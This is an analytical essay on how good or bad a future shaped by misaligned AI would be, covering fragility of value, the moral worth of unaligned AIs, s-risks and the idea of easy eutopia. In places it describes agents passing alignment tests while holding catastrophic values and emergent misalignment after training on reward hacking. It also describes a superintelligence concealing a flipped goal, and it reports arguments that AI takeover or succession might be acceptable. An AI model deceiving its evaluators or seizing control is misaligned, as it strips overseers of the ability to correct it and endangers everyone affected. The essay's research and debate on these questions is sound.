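A powerful enough AI that didn't care about forests would probably take them, because it could use the land and energy for things it did care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalized this reasoning in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). They treated human value as a list of attributes and found conditions under which every goal that omits one attribute leads to catastrophe. Neth later pointed out in a review that a goal might include every attribute and still be simpler than human value in some other way.

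Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, cover that possibility too. In their model, researchers train a powerful agent and deploy it if its values are similar enough to human values. A function f gives the value that humans place on each possible state of the world, and g gives the value that the agent places on it. As the agent's optimising power k grows, it shifts probability towards the states that g rates highest. One simple way for it to do so is to weight each state x by

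p(x) × exp(k × g(x)),

where p(x) is the state's initial probability, and then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if expected human value sinks to the lowest level in the model as k grows without limit. This has to happen for all starting probabilities and all methods of optimising.

Their simplest example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Humans assign a value of 0.9 to the state where both trains go straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to the states where only one turns, depending on which, and 0 to the state where both turn and crash. The agent assigns the same values to the first three states but 1 to the crash. The table illustrates the formula by applying it to these values, with all four states equally likely at the start.

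| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.006 |

When an agent has little power, an error in its goals makes it hardly worse than someone flipping switches at random, but the same error is fatal once the agent is good at getting what it wants.

This agent is wrong about one state in four, so it passes any test that allows 25% disagreement. Cross and colleagues prove that if humans rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic agent can pass any test that allows an error about even one state. A junction with 20 switches has about a million states, so the researchers would have to rule out an error rate of one in a million. They could be less strict if humans rated many states as perfect, because a catastrophic agent would have to misjudge all of those as well.

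If the world varies continuously, catastrophic agents can pass any test that allows some error, however small. The proof starts with a copy of human values and adds a thin spike of value at the worst possible state. If the spike is thin enough, a test that samples states will almost never land on it, but an agent with unlimited optimising power will end up there.

The third version of the model addresses Neth's point. The agent cares about everything that humans care about and always prefers more of each attribute, but it may trade them off at different rates than humans do. Cross and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. On a fixed budget, it can buy better ingredients only by serving fewer meals. The best available combinations form a curve, where the AI can't improve one attribute without giving up some of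 the other. Every point on that curve is the best outcome under some goal that values both attributes. One such goal would have the AI serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

How bad that is depends on how humans rate that end of the curve. People may still want a great many dull meals, but not meals that nobody can bear to eat. The agent can do no worse than the point on the curve that humans like least. Cross and colleagues find that this point is the worst possible state only if the range of possible outcomes has an unusual shape. An AI that had every human concern but weighted them wrongly would therefore usually stop short of the worst outcome, though it might still lose most of what people wanted.

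These results don't establish how likely a catastrophe is. Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic values can pass the tests, but they describe the thin spike as unnatural and expect that most natural values passing a strict test would be well aligned. To estimate the risk, they would need a probability for each set of values that training might produce. They consider assuming that training favours simple values, but simplicity depends on the formal language used to describe the values. Changing that language can make the probability of any particular set of values as large or small as one likes. Their practical lesson is to limit how hard an AI optimises. A *quantilizer*, for example, might choose from the top 1% of actions instead of always taking the best.

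### Do trained AIs leave things out?

In AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace disputes the premise that the outcomes superhuman AIs want will probably be "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights". Differences in values are not enough to establish this. People's values also differ, and few would say that a world run on a stranger's values was no better than an empty one.

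Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a reason to expect AI values to be fairly close to human ones. Large language models learn from text that people wrote, so they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He argues that the orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't apply to them. He thinks an intelligence without such values couldn't tell what was relevant and would be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities it had to consider.

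A superintelligence would therefore probably have come across the idea of boredom. But it could understand what people value without wanting any of it. As Dung notes, companies also train their language models further with reinforcement learning, and that could give a system goals it did not get from the text it was trained on. Heylighen himself believes that language models have no goals of their own and cannot feel. If he is right, they are unlikely to take over, but if they did, there might be nobody left to benefit from anything they built.

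### Would the AIs' own lives count?

A future might also be valuable because the AIs in it had good lives. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* explains that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in a 2018 essay on when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable, distinguished whether an AI's welfare matters from whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. For example, a dictator's pain matters, but that is no reason to hope his plans succeed.

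Christiano thought that people sympathise with their AI "descendants" because they picture them as children. He wrote that it would be just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. But he could also imagine an unaligned AI that deserved to take over. In his example, people simulate evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than their own, then test whether its members are nice, and in particular whether they would hand their own world to another decent civilisation rather than risk extinction. If they pass, people give them control of the real world. These beings might make good successors even though nobody had aligned them with human goals.

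Christiano still preferred aligned AI because it would give people time to decide whether some other kind of mind should inherit the universe. They could still hand the universe over later, but they couldn't take it back from a misaligned AI. He regarded building a good but unaligned successor as a plausible fallback if alignment proved too hard.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett was more optimistic in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). He addressed total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of welfare, regardless of whose it is. He argued that wanting paperclips is as reasonable as wanting luxury watches, and that an AI that took conscious satisfaction in its paperclips would add to the total just as a watch collector does. He expects complex minds to become conscious fairly readily. Octopuses seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans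 was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Humans would also be easy to match by this standard, because few of them are total utilitarians and most would rather preserve wilderness than replace it with computers full of happy minds. Barnett concluded that, for a total utilitarian, the value of alignment work is very uncertain and plausibly about neutral.

But Barnett's "unaligned AI" covers much more than misaligned takeover. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he expects unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade with people instead of overthrowing governments. A world that humans and AIs share could be worth far more than one that AIs have seized, so his optimism doesn't fully apply to takeover.

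Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that most of the value in the future will come from people deliberately trying to create it, and that any happiness arising as a by-product of economic activity would be tiny in comparison. Suppose people devote 1% of their resources to creating the best lives they can, and each unit of resources used this way yields 1,000 times as much welfare as a unit used in ordinary economic activity. That 1% would produce 91% of all the welfare. An AI civilisation whose economy produced as much welfare per unit of resources, but which made no deliberate effort to create good lives, would be worth about 9% as much as the human one.

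Barnett answered that AIs might engineer intense happiness for themselves, and that selfish happiness counts as much as any other kind. Greenblatt replied that selfish beings have little reason to create vast numbers of others, so they would use their resources very inefficiently by utilitarian standards. Their disagreement therefore depends largely on whether AIs would want to fill the universe with happy minds.

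Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, used a toy model to argue that humans are the better bet. Suppose there are a million possible moral outlooks. Humans hold 1,000 of them, including total utilitarianism, and give each equal weight, so an AI aligned with humanity gives total utilitarianism a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI instead holds S outlooks drawn at random. It has an S in 1,000,000 chance of including total utilitarianism, and gives it a weight of 1/S if it does. The expected weight is

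(S/1,000,000) × (1/S) = 1/1,000,000,

which is a thousand times smaller.

That factor of a thousand comes entirely from the assumption that the AI's outlooks are random. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training on human text gives the AI the same mix of outlooks as humans. The expected weight then rises to about 1/10,000, only ten times smaller than for aligned AI. So Shah's model strongly supports alignment only if an AI is unlikely to acquire human values by accident.

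Barnett also asked whether Shah should be just as worried about future generations of humans, since utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago. Shah replied that he shares more background with future humans than with an unaligned AI, so he expects their values to be closer to his. He was also less confident than Barnett that AIs would feel pleasure and pain. Animals evolved to learn and think with the same brain, but engineers can separate the two, so AIs may not need the feelings that help animals learn. Still, Shah agreed that the value of alignment work is very uncertain for total utilitarians and said it could plausibly be negative.

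### Would a superintelligence discover what is right?

If there are moral truths, a superintelligence might discover and act on them. Müller and Cannon, two critics of the orthogonality thesis whom Dung discusses, argue that something better than humans at all other reasoning should also be better at moral reasoning, and so should be able to see that paperclips are not a worthwhile goal. Railton adds that moral learning and other learning may depend on each other, partly because psychopaths have both cognitive and moral deficits.

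Dung replies that a superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in history and not care about their conclusions. If all it wants is paperclips, adopting a better goal would probably mean fewer paperclips, so it has no reason to change. Humans seem to revise their deepest goals, but he suggests that their deepest goals may really be basic drives, such as eating and breathing, which they don't revise. He adds that AIs may work differently from humans. His reply is most convincing for a machine with one fixed goal. A system with a jumble of half-formed goals, some learned from human writing, might revise them much as people do.

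Haggstrom's more philosophical argument has three premises: there are objective moral truths (*moral realism*), they are knowable, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it (*moral internalism*). On this argument, a superintelligence would know the moral truths and so be motivated to follow them. In a 2020 survey of philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. The true figure is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

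Dung argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. Internalists have to explain people who know a lot about ethics but feel no inclination to act on it, such as a psychopathic professor of moral philosophy. They usually say that such people don't sincerely make moral judgements and only use the words. They would have to say the same about a superintelligence that said killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, so the truth of internalism wouldn't prevent that outcome.

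Dung's replies show that a superintelligence needn't be moral, but not how likely it is to be. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that a superintelligence would converge on moral truth can accept all of the replies without changing that estimate.

### AI as humanity's successor

Some people would welcome AI as a successor whether or not it shared human values. *IABIED Book Review*, which discusses Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, calls them *AI successionists*. They think it wouldn't matter if a misaligned superintelligence drove humanity extinct, because the AI would take over from people and live by different values, much as people took over from chimpanzees.

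The comparison between humans and chimpanzees shows that one kind of creature can displace another, but not that the newcomer's future is worth having. People who prefer a human world to a chimpanzee one usually point to friendship, music, science and the like, and nobody knows whether a misaligned AI would have anything comparable. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky responds to a similar view by arguing that welcoming strange minds is itself a human value. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't share that value, so anyone who hopes for a wonderful alien civilisation has to make sure that the AI in charge wants one too.

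A more cautious proposal is to deliberately hand over power to AIs that people have good reason to trust. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, published by Forethought in June 2026, argues for this. It accepts that the results might seem alien, but argues that a human-run future will probably be far from the best possible and that human values will change drastically over long periods anyway. It also suggests a deal in which current human values govern the nearby region of space, while more distant regions go towards producing as much value as possible. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so reserving a million for humanity would use only 0.005% of them. Such a handover is one of the options Christiano wanted to keep open, and people could choose it only if they had first avoided a takeover.

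Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, questions whether human approval should be the standard. He thinks the cosmos probably contains a "cosmic host" of beings far more powerful than humans, such as alien superintelligences, the creators of a simulation that humans live in, or gods. He suggests that the host may have norms, which humanity has both moral and selfish reasons to respect. If there are objective moral truths, he sees little reason to think humans would find them more reliably than the average member of the host. He therefore wants people to build a superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen".

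It is unclear whether the host would want humans to align AI with human values. Bostrom thinks human wants are fairly easy to satisfy, since people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies. If misaligned AIs tend to be greedier, the host may prefer that humans solve alignment. But if alignment failures everywhere produce AIs with the same goal, and the host consists mostly of such AIs, it might welcome another. This is highly speculative, and we can't estimate from it what a misaligned future would be worth. But it is a reason to want an AI that cooperates with others, even for someone who is sure that human values are good.

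### What difference the answer makes

The value of preventing a takeover depends on the gap between the two futures. Let A be the value of the aligned future, M the value of the misaligned one, and p the probability of takeover. If these are the only two possibilities, the expected value of the future is

(1 − p)A + pM.

Reducing p by D therefore gains D(A − M). The illustration below sets A at 100 and extinction at 0, and assumes the risk of takeover falls by one percentage point, so D is 0.01.

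| Misaligned future | M | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A rich civilisation of conscious AIs | 80 | 0.2 |
| No better than an empty universe | 0 | 1 |
| As bad as the aligned future is good | −100 | 2 |

Moderate disagreements about M make little difference to the gain. In another exchange, Greenblatt guessed that AIs that took over might capture 10–30% of the value of the future, and Barnett estimated that unaligned AI built soon would have 15% of the value of aligned AI. With A at 100, the gain is then between 0.7 and 0.9, close to the 1 it would be if a misaligned future were worthless. Someone who gives a misaligned AI a 10% chance of discovering morality and doing as well as an aligned one, and otherwise expects nothing of value, would set M at 10 and get a gain of 0.9.

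Barnett's total utilitarian argument makes a larger difference because it both lowers A and raises M. If humans would spend most of the universe's resources on things that hardly matter to a total utilitarian, A might be only 20. With M at 15, the gain is just 0.05. If M were higher than A, preventing a takeover would make the future worse by total utilitarian standards.

A negative M increases the gain instead. At −100, the gain is double what it would be if the misaligned future were worthless, and the formula has no lower limit on M.

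## Could the outcome be worse than extinction?

A future has negative value if its misery outweighs everything good in it. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) reserves the term s-risk for risks of severe suffering that would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. An s-risk doesn't have to make the whole future worse than nothing. Suppose the reachable galaxies held the 10³² biological people who might fit there, and nearly all of them were happy, but one in a million lived in torment. That would be 10²⁶ people in torment, roughly a quadrillion times as many as have ever lived.

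Sotala and Gloor call this an *astronomical suffering outcome*. In a *net suffering outcome*, miserable lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time, though later generations might reverse this. In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, they do so over the whole of history. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally, might accept a period of net suffering if it led to much more happiness later, but they would always want to avoid the pan-generational kind. People who think no amount of happiness can make up for torture might prefer an empty universe even to the future in the illustration.

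The argument that the worst of these outcomes would be worse than extinction starts from individual lives. Bostrom's chart of risks had a column for "hellish" severity, one step beyond "terminal", but he put no concrete outcomes in it. Sotala and Gloor fill it by analogy with a single person, for whom death is terminal and long torture followed by death is worse. They cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated being unable to get out of bed, or needing a feeding tube to live, as worse than death. Those answers are mostly predictions, and people may adapt better than they expect, but some people do choose euthanasia where it is legal. The analogy works best if everyone is suffering. If only some people are, the comparison with extinction depends on how much other people's happiness counts against their misery.

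### How superintelligence could cause or prevent it

Suffering on a huge scale could be a by-product of some other goal. Factory farming is a precedent, since hardly anyone involved wants the animals to suffer. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, puts the number of land animals killed for meat at about 70 billion a year by 2020. A superintelligence might treat its workers the same way. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, so an AI that needed trillions of robots or software agents might build them to feel pain if that was the most efficient way to make them work. Sotala and Gloor add that it might leave out pleasure. On one psychological theory, fear and disgust trigger specific responses, while joy encourages creatures to play and helps them build skills and friendships, which the AI may not want its workers to do.

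Even an AI that cared about suffering might cause it if it was in a hurry. A strictly utilitarian superintelligence that believed Bostrom's estimates of the lives lost with each second of delay might use suffering robots to settle space rather than spend a year designing contented ones. How likely an AI is to create suffering depends on what can suffer. If very simple programs can, an indifferent AI would create suffering all the time without noticing, but if suffering requires something like a human sense of self, such an AI might rarely create any.

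Threats between powerful agents could also lead to an outcome worse than extinction. Suppose one superintelligence wants to prevent suffering, and another wants only territory. The second could threaten to create billions of tortured minds unless the first gives up some galaxies. The threat works only because the first AI cares about suffering, so its good values make it vulnerable. Both would prefer a deal to the threat being carried out, but people sometimes go to war even when a deal would have left both sides better off. DiGiovanni expects the known causes of these failures to reach a deal to apply to AIs as well, to the extent that they behave like rational players in a game.

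Some people would also cause suffering on purpose. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the makers of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. With 20 billion galaxies and about 8 billion people, each person would get two or three. If one person in a million were a committed sadist, about 8,000 sadists would own some 20,000 galaxies. The AI in this example does exactly what its makers asked, so alignment in the narrow sense wouldn't prevent the suffering.

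Superintelligence could also prevent suffering. With a single extra rule, an AI with the final say everywhere could forbid torture in every galaxy. It could also stop competition from eroding people's welfare, as it does in Bostrom's example of a world where copied human minds work without rest because anxious workers turn out to be the most productive. It might even relieve suffering that no agent causes, such as disease and predation among animals on other planets, if there are any.

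### The near-miss argument

Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering. An AI that wants paperclips has no reason to torture anyone unless torture helps it make paperclips. But if an AI has learned in detail what people love and hate, a small error might make it aim for what they hate. Brian Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that many AIs with almost the right values could therefore cause much more suffering than one with unrelated values.

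He gives two simplified examples. In SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect formula V for human values and is told to maximise it, but a cosmic ray flips a sign in its memory. The AI then maximises −V and spreads through the galaxies, creating whatever people would consider worst. In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the cosmos with happy creatures, but it slightly misunderstands happiness and produces minds with depression or schizophrenia. The suffering in the second example is much less intense because the AI isn't trying to cause it.

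In SignFlip, where an AI's values are reversed, giving the AI good values can be harmful. If people persuaded everyone to care about insects, the flipped AI would torment insects too. Tomasik supposes that a typical future would contain a millionth of the physically possible suffering. An AI that opposed suffering could at best remove that millionth, but a flipped one would create all the suffering possible. If the chance of a flip is q, the expected suffering is about q times the maximum, compared with 0.000001 times the maximum for an AI that doesn't care. Giving an AI concern for suffering would then do more harm than good if q were greater than one in a million.

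Both numbers are guesses, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. If an indifferent AI ran enough suffering workers and simulations to reach a thousandth of the maximum, the near-miss argument would hold only if the chance of a flip exceeded one in a thousand. The argument therefore gets weaker as one expects worse outcomes from unrelated values.

The relevant q is also much smaller than the chance that an engineer drops a minus sign, because the error has to survive every check and end up in a system that nobody can switch off. Sign errors do get into real training runs. DiGiovanni mentions a case at OpenAI in which researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it maximise such text instead. People can spot a flipped goal in a weak model as soon as they read its output, but a superintelligence might hide the error until it was too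 late.

*Mediocre AI safety as existential risk* raises a similar worry about alignment methods that work by modelling humans. One reader replied asking for a more realistic example than Tomasik's two, one that might plausibly result from doing 95% of the necessary research. The best candidate so far is *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes follow-up work in which the same thing happened after training on examples of reward hacking, where a model games a test instead of doing the task. In another case, it happened even though the training data contained no misbehaviour.

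Emergent misalignment resembles a near miss because a fairly small amount of training can turn a helpful character into something like its opposite. It makes Tomasik's worry more credible than the cosmic ray scenario does. But a model that makes cruel remarks in some conversations is very different from one that steadily pursues cruelty for years, and we can't tell from these experiments how often the first would become the second.

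Tomasik isn't sure that near misses are worse overall. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might at least avoid the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate them whenever it was useful. He expects the risk of a near miss to rise and then fall as people do more alignment research, because it takes some research to get an AI close to human values, and perfect research would prevent a miss. Nobody knows whether more research would now raise or lower that risk. Vinding, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, reports that Tomasik gives a probability of only 52% to the claim that human-controlled AGI would lead to less suffering in expectation than uncontrolled AGI.

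### Proposed safeguards

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) proposes keeping an AI's design far from any design that would produce a fate worse than death. An AI that contains a full account of human values, V, is only one error away from an AI that maximises −V. So he thinks that early systems should not contain V, and should instead carry out limited tasks and avoid side effects that their operators haven't approved. If people help to train such a system by labelling outcomes, they should give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". The system then has no description of fates worse than death to aim for, and no blackmailer can use that description to find the most effective threat.

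He also considers a decoy, in which engineers tell the AI that the worst possible event is someone writing a certain meaningless number on a piece of paper. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But he thinks the decoy would fail, because the AI would realise that nobody would bother to write the number unless the AI cared about it, and would leave that concern out of its successor. A possible repair is to choose an event that would happen occasionally anyway, and to make the AI dislike it enough to attract threats but not enough to spend all its effort preventing it.

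Researchers who study conflict between AIs have a related idea, the *surrogate goal*. An AI that hates suffering might adopt an equally strong dislike of a certain arrangement of stones, so that blackmailers threaten to arrange stones rather than to torture people. This is one kind of *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off than they would be by default. The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun drafting policies that would make AIs more likely to use such methods, and plans to turn them into concrete requests to AI companies in 2026.

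Sotala and Gloor suggest a *fallback goal*, a simpler, less ambitious aim that takes over if the main one fails a safety check. They warn against choosing "reduce suffering" as the fallback, since other AIs could then create suffering to gain leverage.

Yudkowsky's separation is harder to achieve now than it seemed in 2017. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of what people fear most, so engineers can no longer rely on a system lacking that knowledge, though they can still try to keep it out of the system's goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk led work on *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour during training, so that the model is less likely to behave badly without the instruction. The Center reports that this can prevent emergent misalignment. An AI with too little information about human values to build a hell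 may also have too little to build a utopia. Yudkowsky recommends separation only for early systems, which would leave the larger task of building a utopia for later.

### How likely are these outcomes?

Soares puts the probability of each of the seven-point scale's two dystopia categories below 0.5% if AI is misaligned. Yudkowsky expects something similar because he thinks most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills everyone. To do worse, it would have to want or identify particular terrible states, and there are far fewer of those. Gloor thinks extremely good outcomes are much likelier than extremely bad ones, because people will try to bring about the good ones and the bad ones require things to go wrong in very specific ways. DiGiovanni accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction and that there is no direct evidence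 for them.

One reader of Soares's estimates put the chance of Weak Dystopia, the milder of the two categories, much higher, at 30%. The reader argued that developers train AIs on targets that are meaningful to humans, such as predicting what people will do, but that aren't what people value. An AI that pushed such a target to the extreme might fill the universe with distorted people instead of paperclips. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that even successful alignment with present-day values could preserve and amplify existing moral failings, and perhaps lock them in.

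The evidence is strongest for suffering as a by-product, since people already cause it on a large scale. Farming shows that a society can become richer and more humane towards its own members while treating other creatures much worse. But it doesn't show that the same will happen with digital minds, which might not be able to suffer and might need few resources to be happy. The evidence that training could produce deliberate malice is newer and weaker. In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk investigated whether training AIs on games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss makes them spiteful in other situations, but it had not yet published this work.

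Carl Shulman gives a reason to doubt that suffering would outweigh happiness. If some civilisations use part of their resources to create as much pleasure or as much pain as possible, those resources might produce most of the pleasure and pain that exists. Even a slight preference for creating pleasure would then make happiness outweigh suffering. As Sotala and Gloor point out, this assumes that intense pleasure takes no more resources to produce than intense pain and matters as much. Even if that is true, enormous numbers of minds could still suffer.

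### The one-in-10²² argument

The exact probability would hardly matter if bad futures could be far worse than good futures are good. MacAskill and Assadi make this argument in their January 2026 Forethought essay on existential risk. Many people feel that a happy, free and peaceful society of a hundred billion people would be close to the best possible future. On that view, filling more galaxies with happy people adds little. But if all the resources of the solar system supported a huge number of beings in excruciating pain, making that hell ten times larger would seem to make it many times worse, perhaps ten times.

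MacAskill and Assadi use a gamble to test the view that one solar system of agony is already about as bad as things can get. A decision-maker can let this hell happen, or use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before the hell begins or make the hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times larger is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. Someone who holds the view should accept a much higher chance of the larger hell, which seems reckless.

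There are about 10²² reachable star systems. If the good society is worth 1 and a hell in one star system is worth −1, a cosmos devoted entirely to suffering is worth −10²². With a probability p of that cosmos and the good society otherwise, survival is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10²²,

which is negative if p is greater than about one in 10²². Nobody can be that sure about anything in the far future. Soares's rounding limit of 0.5% is about 5 × 10¹⁹ times too high to settle the question.

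MacAskill and Assadi argue against the idea that limits on value support Bostrom's Maxipok rule. They show that a limit on good without a matching limit on bad would reverse the rule, but they don't conclude that people should want extinction.

A critic can reject the limit on how good an outcome can be. If a utopia in every star system is worth 10²² and a cosmos of suffering is worth −10²², survival is bad in expectation only if the cosmos of suffering is more likely than the utopia. A critic can also accept that a larger hell is always worse but deny that it gets worse in proportion to its size. MacAskill and Assadi say that one can always make a hell twice as bad by making it much bigger, but this would be true even if badness grew very slowly with size. The table shows how much this matters, with the value of the good society fixed at 1.

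| How badness grows with the number of star systems | Value of the worst cosmos | Survival is bad in expectation if its probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | −10²² | 1 in 10²² |
| With the square root | −10¹¹ | 1 in 100 billion |
| By 1 for each tenfold increase | −23 | About 4% |
| Not at all | −1 | 50% |

In the third row, badness has no limit, but someone who thinks the worst cosmos has a 1% chance can still be glad that humanity survives. So the argument works only if badness grows roughly in proportion to size, which is a much stronger claim than saying that badness has no limit.

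Another reply is to question the use of expected value when probabilities are so small. Limiting the value of good outcomes is attractive partly because it stops a tiny chance of an enormous utopia from dominating every decision. But if bad outcomes have no such limit, a tiny chance of an enormous hell dominates every decision instead. Anyone who adopted the first limit for that reason has the same reason to want some protection against tiny chances of hell.

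Human extinction would not guarantee the value of zero that the calculation assigns to it. A misaligned superintelligence that killed everyone would still control the stars and might create suffering of its own. If humanity simply disappeared, aliens might do the same. The argument therefore gives a reason to prefer an AI takeover to human survival only if the AI is less likely than people to create a hell.

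### What follows for priorities

Gloor calls a moral view *downside-focused* if, given the facts, it recommends making bad outcomes less likely rather than making good ones more likely. Some people hold such a view because they give suffering extra weight. Others think creating happy people is no benefit in itself, so misery counts against a future but new happy lives hardly count in its favour. They may still care a great deal about extinction because people alive now would die.

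For views in between, the answer depends on what each kind of work can achieve. Suppose one project makes a utopia one percentage point more likely, and another makes an equally large hell 0.01 percentage points less likely. The first is 100 times as valuable if suffering and happiness count equally, and the two are equally valuable if suffering counts 100 times as much. Gloor roughly guesses that the dividing line is at about that ratio, or perhaps 1,000 to be cautious, when comparing extreme suffering with extreme happiness. If the second project reduced the chance of hell by ten times as much, the two projects would be equally valuable at a ratio of 10.

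Preventing extinction from pandemics or nuclear war is not a promising way to reduce suffering, because the survivors might settle space and take suffering with them. Gloor thinks it could even increase suffering slightly. He is unsure, because a catastrophe that people survived might leave worse values and more conflict behind. Alignment is harder to judge because it could stop an indifferent AI from creating suffering as a by-product, but it could also cause near misses or give a cruel ruler an obedient superintelligence. DiGiovanni concludes that it is unlikely to reliably reduce s-risks. Gloor is more positive. He expects alignment work to be neutral or slightly good by default, and very good if researchers take special care to avoid the worst failures.

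Both recommend work that helps AIs avoid destructive conflict. DiGiovanni also favours better security and internal checks at AI companies, so that a malevolent person can't take control of a powerful system, and more coordination between companies, because a race discourages precautions against unlikely disasters. People who mainly hope for a utopia have good reasons to want all of this too. The two camps differ over how much risk of a hell to accept for a better chance of a utopia. An AI that knows less about human values may be the safer choice for people who mainly want to avoid a hell, but it may disappoint those who mainly hope for a utopia.

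DiGiovanni argues that uncertainty about ethics strengthens the case for reducing s-risks, because almost every moral view condemns extreme suffering, while views differ on what makes a future good. MacAskill has argued that this uncertainty favours preventing extinction instead, so that people have time to work out what matters. DiGiovanni replies that people may lose that chance in other ways, for instance if AIs take control or if space settlers spread too far apart to coordinate.

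Even writers who strongly prioritize preventing suffering advise against trying to make extinction more likely. Gloor imagines two altruists who both think creating happiness is a tenth as important as reducing suffering, but disagree about how well the future will go. If they sabotaged each other's work whenever they disagreed, both would achieve less, and he thinks the same is true of people whose values differ. He recommends that people worried about suffering look for ways to reduce it that others can support, such as making an AI's failures less terrible without making its success less likely.

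## If alignment succeeds, how good will the future be?

Soares's estimate of about 100% for Strong Utopia assumes a superintelligence aimed at what people would ideally want. Many people expect a future nearly as good from an AI that merely follows instructions. They reason that it would end disease and poverty and that people would then live as they liked, leaving little to improve. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought call this view *easy eutopia* (eutopia is their word for a near-best future) and think it is probably wrong.

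Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Wars have stopped, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this would be far better than the present world, but they doubt that it would be "mostly great", by which they mean at least half as good as a best feasible future.

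### Mistakes that nobody notices

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments and inherited rank. Even the victims often didn't see that these arrangements were wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill blame these wrongs on prevailing moral beliefs rather than a lack of resources.

People of almost every moral outlook also see a catastrophe in the present world, though they disagree about what it is. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, over 100 times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases, and devout believers see most of humanity following the wrong faith. They can't all be right, but if any of them is, most people are overlooking a catastrophe.

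This is good evidence that serious moral error is normal, but weaker evidence about a very rich future. Medicine developed by a superintelligence would presumably save the children, so the argument depends on mistakes that would persist even with abundance.

Society could still make mistakes in how it treats digital minds. If people own them as they now own software, most of the minds in existence might live much worse lives than they could have. If the law gives them full voting rights instead, they could multiply until they outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values matter in some special way. Society could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. A universe of "happiness machines", blissful but without autonomy or growth, would be close to ideal if only experience counts, and nearly worthless if knowledge and friendship matter for their own sake. People on both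 sides of that dispute can support the same policies today, because health and money help with either goal. They would have to support different policies once engineers could design minds from scratch.

The inhabitants of a flawed utopia also might not complain. If it is good to create happy people, a common-sense utopia confined to one solar system falls short because it leaves out nearly all the happy people who could have existed, and people who never exist can't object.

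### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be closer to a product of its parts than to a sum. As in the earlier example of an AI that missed one ingredient of value out of ten, a complete failure on any factor would then ruin the whole. Several smaller shortfalls can also do great damage together. As an illustration, suppose there are ten factors, such as freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds, and a civilisation scores 0.8 on each. The future is then worth

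0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11,

or about 11% of the best.

| Score on each of ten factors | Value if the factors average | Value if they multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 90% |

The civilisation would need about 0.93 on every factor for a mostly-great future and 0.99 for a near-best one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's own model draws each factor's score at random, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. The average score is 0.5 however many factors there are, but each extra factor halves the expected value of the future. With five factors, the expected value is about 0.03. One future in a thousand reaches 0.48, and about 1.5% reach half that, 0.24.

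These results assume that the factors are independent, and they may well not be. A civilisation wise enough to treat digital minds well might be wise about most other things too. If it has an even chance of scoring 1 on all ten factors or 0.6 on all ten, its average score on each factor is still 0.8, but the expected value of the future is about 50% instead of 11%. If people trusted superintelligent advice on every question, that advice could link the factors in this way, raising or lowering all the scores together.

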